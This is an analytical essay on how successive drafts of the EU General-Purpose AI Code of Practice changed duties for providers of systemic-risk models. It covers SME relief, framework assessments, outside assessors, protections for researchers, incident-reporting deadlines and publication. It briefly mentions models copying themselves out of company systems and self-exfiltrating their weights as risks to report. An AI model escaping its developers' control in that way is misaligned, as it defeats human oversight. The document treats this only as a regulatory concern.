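Suppose, for example, that an independent company with 40 staff and €5 million in turnover trains a new systemic-risk model, and a company with 2,000 staff trains an equally risky one. Neither model is similar enough to an older one to qualify for an exemption.

| | 40 staff | 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Responsibility at executive and board level; whistleblowing channels and protections | The same |
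| Second draft | KPIs suggest one responsible executive and oversight by part of the board; whistleblower protections encouraged | KPIs suggest a Chief Risk Officer, a risk function and internal audit; whistleblower protections required |
| Third draft | Simpler roles or a recognised standard; nine items on risk assessment and mitigation in the Model Report; no retaliation | Full roles or a recognised standard; fourteen items; no retaliation |
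| Final Code | Simpler roles; less detail in the Model Report where capacity requires it; non-retaliation as an example of good culture | Full roles; full detail; the same example |

The smaller company has slightly fewer appointments to make and slightly less paperwork to do. Under the third draft, it would have been spared much more work if its model had counted as safely derived, because it could then have reused earlier tests and released the model without outside assessors. The larger company would have received the same exemption for such a model. If the larger company bought the smaller one, the group rule would probably end the SME relief, even if the model stayed the same.

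### How many small companies could benefit

The Chairs wrote all three drafts assuming that only a few companies would provide systemic-risk models. In the first two, they warned that they might need a more detailed system of tiers if this assumption proved wrong. By March 2025, information from the AI Office seemed to confirm it. The Chairs did not say how many of these companies, if any, were SMEs.

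A rough calculation suggests that training a model that reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is too expensive for most small companies but not all of them. Suppose a company rents chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. Reaching the threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours, or €14 million at €2 an hour. Staff, data, experiments and failed runs would add a lot to that. A well-funded start-up could afford it, and more small companies will be able to if computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same.

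Such a start-up might not need much help. Under the third draft, a company counted as an SME if it met the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits. A start-up with 100 employees, €5 million in turnover and €1 billion in the bank would therefore qualify, though it could easily pay for a Chief Risk Officer and an internal auditor. The group rule excluded small laboratories owned by large companies, but the definition did not measure how much money an independent start-up had raised.

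The SME exceptions for systemic-risk models therefore probably matter to very few companies. Many more small firms adapt other companies' models or build products on them. For those that modify a model, the Chairs wrote that any duties should cover only the modification, and left the details to AI Office guidance. ACT's specific requests were about documentation and copyright transparency, which concern providers of general-purpose models more widely. Small firms that build on other companies' models also have an interest in stricter rules for large providers, because they rely on what those providers publish. Hugging Face's complaint about reduced transparency in the third draft reflects that interest.

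## What providers had to assess, report and publish

The other governance commitments required companies to check their own Frameworks, let outsiders test their models, report serious incidents, keep the AI Office informed and publish some information. Between the second and third drafts, the Chairs tightened the rules on outside testing and incident reporting and relaxed those on self-assessment and publication.

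### Checking the Framework

An adequacy assessment is a check on whether a company's Framework is good enough, and an adherence assessment is a check on whether the company has followed it. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made both yearly, and the Chairs asked readers which questions the assessments should cover.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* supplied questions for the assessments and made them more frequent. A company would assess adequacy within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of a new systemic-risk model, or every six months, whichever came sooner. Six months after releasing a model, it would also assess adherence, for example by checking whether it had put the promised safeguards in place. The Chairs wanted the adequacy assessment to reveal weaknesses early enough for the company to fix them during development.

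Providers objected to the paperwork. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the six-monthly assessments "not risk-based" and warned that they would take engineers away from safety work. It proposed updating Frameworks and Model Reports when a model's risk profile changed substantially.

The Chairs largely accepted this in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They removed the separate adherence assessment and divided the adequacy assessment into two:

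- **Model-specific assessment:** Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of a model, the company would send the Office its forecasts of the model's capabilities, the risks identified so far and its plans for tests and safeguards. It would also say whether the model could be dangerous during development, for instance because it could copy itself out of the company's systems.
- **Framework assessment:** The company would review the whole Framework every 12 months, or sooner after a material change. The Chairs chose a long view because some safeguards, especially in security, can take a year to put in place.

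Whenever a company updated a Model Report, it still had to assess whether it had followed the Framework for that model since the last version. If nothing triggered an update, the company never had to assess its past adherence, because the yearly review covered only whether there was strong reason to believe that it would follow the Framework in future.

Suppose a company notifies the AI Office on 1 March 2026 that it will train its first systemic-risk model, and releases the model on 1 September 2026. The table shows the company's deadlines up to 1 September 2027 under each version of the Code, as if that version had been in force throughout.

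| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Yearly assessment of adequacy and adherence, on no set date | The same |
| Second draft | Adequacy by 29 March 2026 | Adequacy by 29 September 2026 and 29 March 2027; adherence on 1 March 2027 |
| Third draft | Model-specific adequacy by 29 March 2026 | Framework assessment by 1 September 2027 |
| Final Code | Framework confirmed by 29 March 2026 | Updated Model Reports by 1 March 2027 and 1 September 2027; Framework assessment, including adherence, by 1 September 2027 |

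The third draft cuts the number of scheduled assessments from four to two. It could require more before release, but only if the company has found significant risks during development, something material has changed and 12 weeks have passed since the last assessment. In this example, a development milestone in July could require an update, but one in May would not.

The final Code dropped the model-specific assessment and restored the backward-looking check. The yearly assessment must cover any cases where the company did not follow its Framework, and the reasons. If these point to a risk of further lapses, the company must plan how to prevent them. This is more demanding than a prediction of compliance, but the company no longer has to send the assessment to the AI Office routinely.

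In the third draft, the Chairs clarified that companies had to update Model Reports only after material changes, not every six months. The final Code added a requirement to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Companies can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is due in less than a month or if the model is similarly safe to an older one. These exceptions address much of the complaint about redundant documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the yearly Framework assessment and a six-monthly reassessment of the most capable models.

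### Outside assessors before release

The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release but left open when testing was appropriate. Some respondents wanted stricter rules and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. In Measure 16.1 of the second draft, the Chairs tried to satisfy both sides by requiring outside assessment of a particular risk only if:

- the company could not provide sufficient evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market; or
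- the company lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the work required sensitive national security information.

This gave companies wide discretion, since they would judge their own evidence and expertise. Measure II.11.1 of the third draft made outside assessment the default, starting on 2 November 2025, for every systemic risk a company had identified. It exempted only safely derived models and those "similarly safe as or safer than" another model on the market.

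The similarity exemption had much the same conditions as the exemption for safely derived models, but the new model did not have to be derived from the older one. The older model also did not need to have gone through the Code's process if it was released before 2 May 2025. The company still compared the models itself, but against a list of conditions that the AI Office could check.

This was a heavier duty overall, although a lack of in-house expertise was no longer enough by itself to require outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the third draft's safeguards were considerably weaker overall than the first draft's, but welcomed the change that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the think tank cep, still found the role of external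 evaluations unclear.

Industry groups mainly objected on legal grounds. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, told Euronews (2025) that the AI Act did not require third-party assessment. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, added that legislators had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessment when negotiating the Act. In a joint industry statement that May, EuroISPA (2025), the association of European internet service providers, also called the requirement unnecessarily burdensome.

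The argument has some force because Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not require outsiders to do it, and the Chairs relied on their own interpretation of Recital 114. However, the Code is voluntary, so a company could decline to sign and demonstrate compliance another way. The argument is stronger if the AI Office comes to treat the Code as the standard for all companies.

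### The fear of pre-approval and the shortage of assessors

Providers also feared that mandatory assessment would, in practice, require them to get someone else's approval before releasing a model. The Chairs answered in the second draft that assessors' results would go into the Model Report, which was due only at release, and that companies could disagree with the assessors if they recorded the disagreement.

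They had also listed the AI Office as a possible assessor, which caused further concern. In the third draft, they stressed that companies could choose any assessor who met the criteria. An unfavourable assessment would therefore not block a release, but the company would have to explain to the AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable.

Qualified assessors might also be scarce. Under the second draft, a company that searched in good faith and found nobody could rely on its own tests and explain why. The Chairs kept a fallback in the third draft but made it stricter. The company had to make its best efforts to find an assessor, for instance by starting early and keeping a public call open for at least two weeks. It could refuse anyone who would not protect its confidential information. If it still found nobody, it had to treat the missing assessment as a source of additional risk and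 uncertainty. A company whose own tests put a model barely within its limits might therefore need more safeguards before release. The start date of November 2025 also made allowance for the shortage.

interface, a European technology policy think tank, wanted to exempt companies only if they could not find a qualified assessor within a four-week search. It argued that a firm requirement would bring new assessors into the market and lower the price, which would particularly help smaller providers.

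The final Code gave a public call of 20 business days as an example of how to search for external assessors, and kept the exemption for similarly safe models. It also dropped the November start date and narrowed the assessors' task from the broader risk assessments in the third draft to model evaluations, which are only one part of those assessments.

### Researchers after release

Outside researchers often find flaws by trying to make a model misbehave. This can break the provider's terms of use, and the researchers may lose their accounts or face legal action. The first draft mentioned promises not to retaliate against them as one way to support independent testing after release, and few respondents objected.

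In the second draft, the Chairs turned this into a "safe harbour" for researchers who followed agreed rules. They also asked providers of closed models for "non-restrictive access", which *Key opportunities for improvement* described as far beyond current norms. The industry paper favoured letting providers choose among approaches such as bug bounties and responsible disclosure.

The Chairs clarified in the third draft that access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, would be enough. Companies could also set stricter entry criteria for more sensitive versions. In other respects the duty grew. Companies had to run a research programme, give free credits to non-commercial researchers and offer access to versions without certain safeguards. They could not retaliate legally or technically against researchers who:

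- did not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- did not misuse confidential user data;
- did not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- followed the company's disclosure process, including its limited wait before publication.

Releasing a model fully open-source was an alternative way to fulfil the Measure.

The final Code keeps the protection and adds free access to a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) where available. But companies need to give access to only "an adequate number" of evaluators, and to none if the model is similarly safe to an older one. The third draft barred companies from storing or analysing researchers' test runs without permission. The final Code lets them do so to assess and mitigate systemic risk, though they still need permission to train on the test runs.

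### Serious incidents

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the first draft repeated the phrase. In the second draft, the Chairs explained that the acceptable delay depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was continuing and whether anyone else could respond, but they set no deadlines. Companies would keep their records for at least 12 months.

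Respondents broadly supported the duty to report serious incidents but asked for clearer deadlines, possibly tiered by severity. The Chairs adapted Article 73 of the Act, which sets reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, to general-purpose models. The final Code kept the four reporting deadlines but changed some of what they cover.

| Deadline for the initial report | Third draft | Change in the final Code |
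|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None to the type of harm |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity incident, or theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | Time runs from learning of the model's involvement, not of the incident |
| 10 days | Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | Covers deaths only |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Explicitly includes mental health |

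If a company learns on 1 October that its model contributed to the irreversible disruption of a power grid, it must send an initial report by 3 October. If it uses the full two days, it must send an update by 31 October. If it resolves the incident on 15 November, it has until 14 January to submit a final report with an analysis of the causes.

This duty became clearer and more demanding. The Chairs also raised the retention period from 12 to 36 months because several respondents found 12 too short, and the final Code extended it to five years. In an open letter, twelve associations called the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome, although they considered the draft a step in the right direction (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*).

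The reporting deadlines still depend on what a company knows. A company that never looks for incidents will rarely have to report any, so the rules on detection matter as much as the length of the deadlines. The third draft gave examples of detection methods, such as tracing a model's outputs and reviewing media reports. The final Code requires companies to review outside sources and make it easier for customers and others to report incidents.

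Under the first draft, companies would have reported near-misses. In the second, the Chairs only encouraged them to do so. In the third, a report on a serious incident had to include any similar near-misses that the company knew about.

### When the AI Office finds out

Under the first draft, providers would send the AI Office their risk reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", particularly the decision to release a model. Providers worried that this implied a need for approval. The Chairs therefore moved the deadline to the day of release in the second draft, while encouraging providers to share the report two weeks earlier. They dropped that encouragement in the third draft.

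The final Code lets a company delay its full Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it finds the risk acceptable. For a model released on 1 September 2026, the full report could arrive as late as 22 September. The duty to send Model Reports became lighter at each stage.

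The third draft's model-specific adequacy assessment would have compensated for this by giving the AI Office a company's forecasts and plans long before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute probably meant this assessment when it welcomed the draft's "mechanism for pre-deployment information sharing". The assessment's removal from the final Code matters more than the 15-day delay, because a regulator that learns of a problem during training has more time to discuss it with the company. The Office still receives the Framework early, but it describes general policy and may reveal little about a particular model.

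The rules on notifying the Office that a model will qualify as a systemic-risk model mainly became clearer. All three drafts required companies to estimate their computing use before training, but by the third they had to do so only if they had reason to expect to exceed the threshold. By then, they also did not have to notify the Office of models they would keep off the EU market. The Chairs asked them to "consider" notifying it if they put such a model into significant internal use. This was a weak request, but in making it the Chairs recognised that a model can pose risks inside a company before anyone else can use it.

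### Records and publication

The documentation duty became lighter in the third draft and heavier in the final Code. In the third draft, the Chairs dropped the requirement to record how many business users a model had, because the Act did not require it and companies probably kept the figure anyway. They also removed the separate requirement for evidence of a whistleblower policy. Companies would have had to keep the remaining records for at least 12 months after retiring a model. Under the final Code, they must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of their main risk decisions, but need not compile them until the AI Office asks.

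The publication requirements became lighter with each new draft. The first draft required providers to publish risk reports. After providers complained about the burden, the Chairs let them publish model cards or system cards, the summaries that companies often release with a new model, instead of full Model Reports. Providers still had to publish at least one of these cards and the Framework.

CCIA Europe (2024), a technology trade association, said that the second draft would jeopardise trade secrets, although the draft let companies remove sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm. The objection therefore makes most sense as a concern about who would decide which harms were disproportionate, or about what companies had to tell the authorities.

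The third draft required companies to publish only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The Chairs acknowledged that publication was already common practice but said the condition fitted the Act better. The condition also gives companies a new argument against publishing, which is that the public does not need a report the AI Office already has in full. The counterargument is that outside researchers may notice errors that the company and the Office have missed, but only if they can see the evidence.

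The final Code keeps the condition and requires only summaries, even of Frameworks. Providers don't have to publish a Framework summary if all their models are similarly safe to older ones. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a group of European Parliament members accused the Commission of allowing public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute. One of them, Brando Benifei, said that providers had won important concessions and had no excuse not to follow the Code.

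### How much companies were already doing

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They searched safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents for passages relevant to each Measure in Commitments II.1 to II.16, which include all the duties described here. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the Measures.

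This weakens the claim that the third draft was generally out of line with industry practice. It does not show that companies already met the requirements, and Stelling and colleagues did not present it as a test of compliance. For example, a company can write about outside testing without promising it for every systemic risk. A majority across sixteen Commitments also does not show that each governance duty had a precedent.

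The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise thought that the third draft drew largely on existing practices and voluntary promises. It estimated that testing, monitoring and transparency would take only a small fraction of the computing needed to train a model covered by the rules. But the industry group CCIA Europe wrote in *AI Act* (2025), published on the same day as the final Code, that the Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers".
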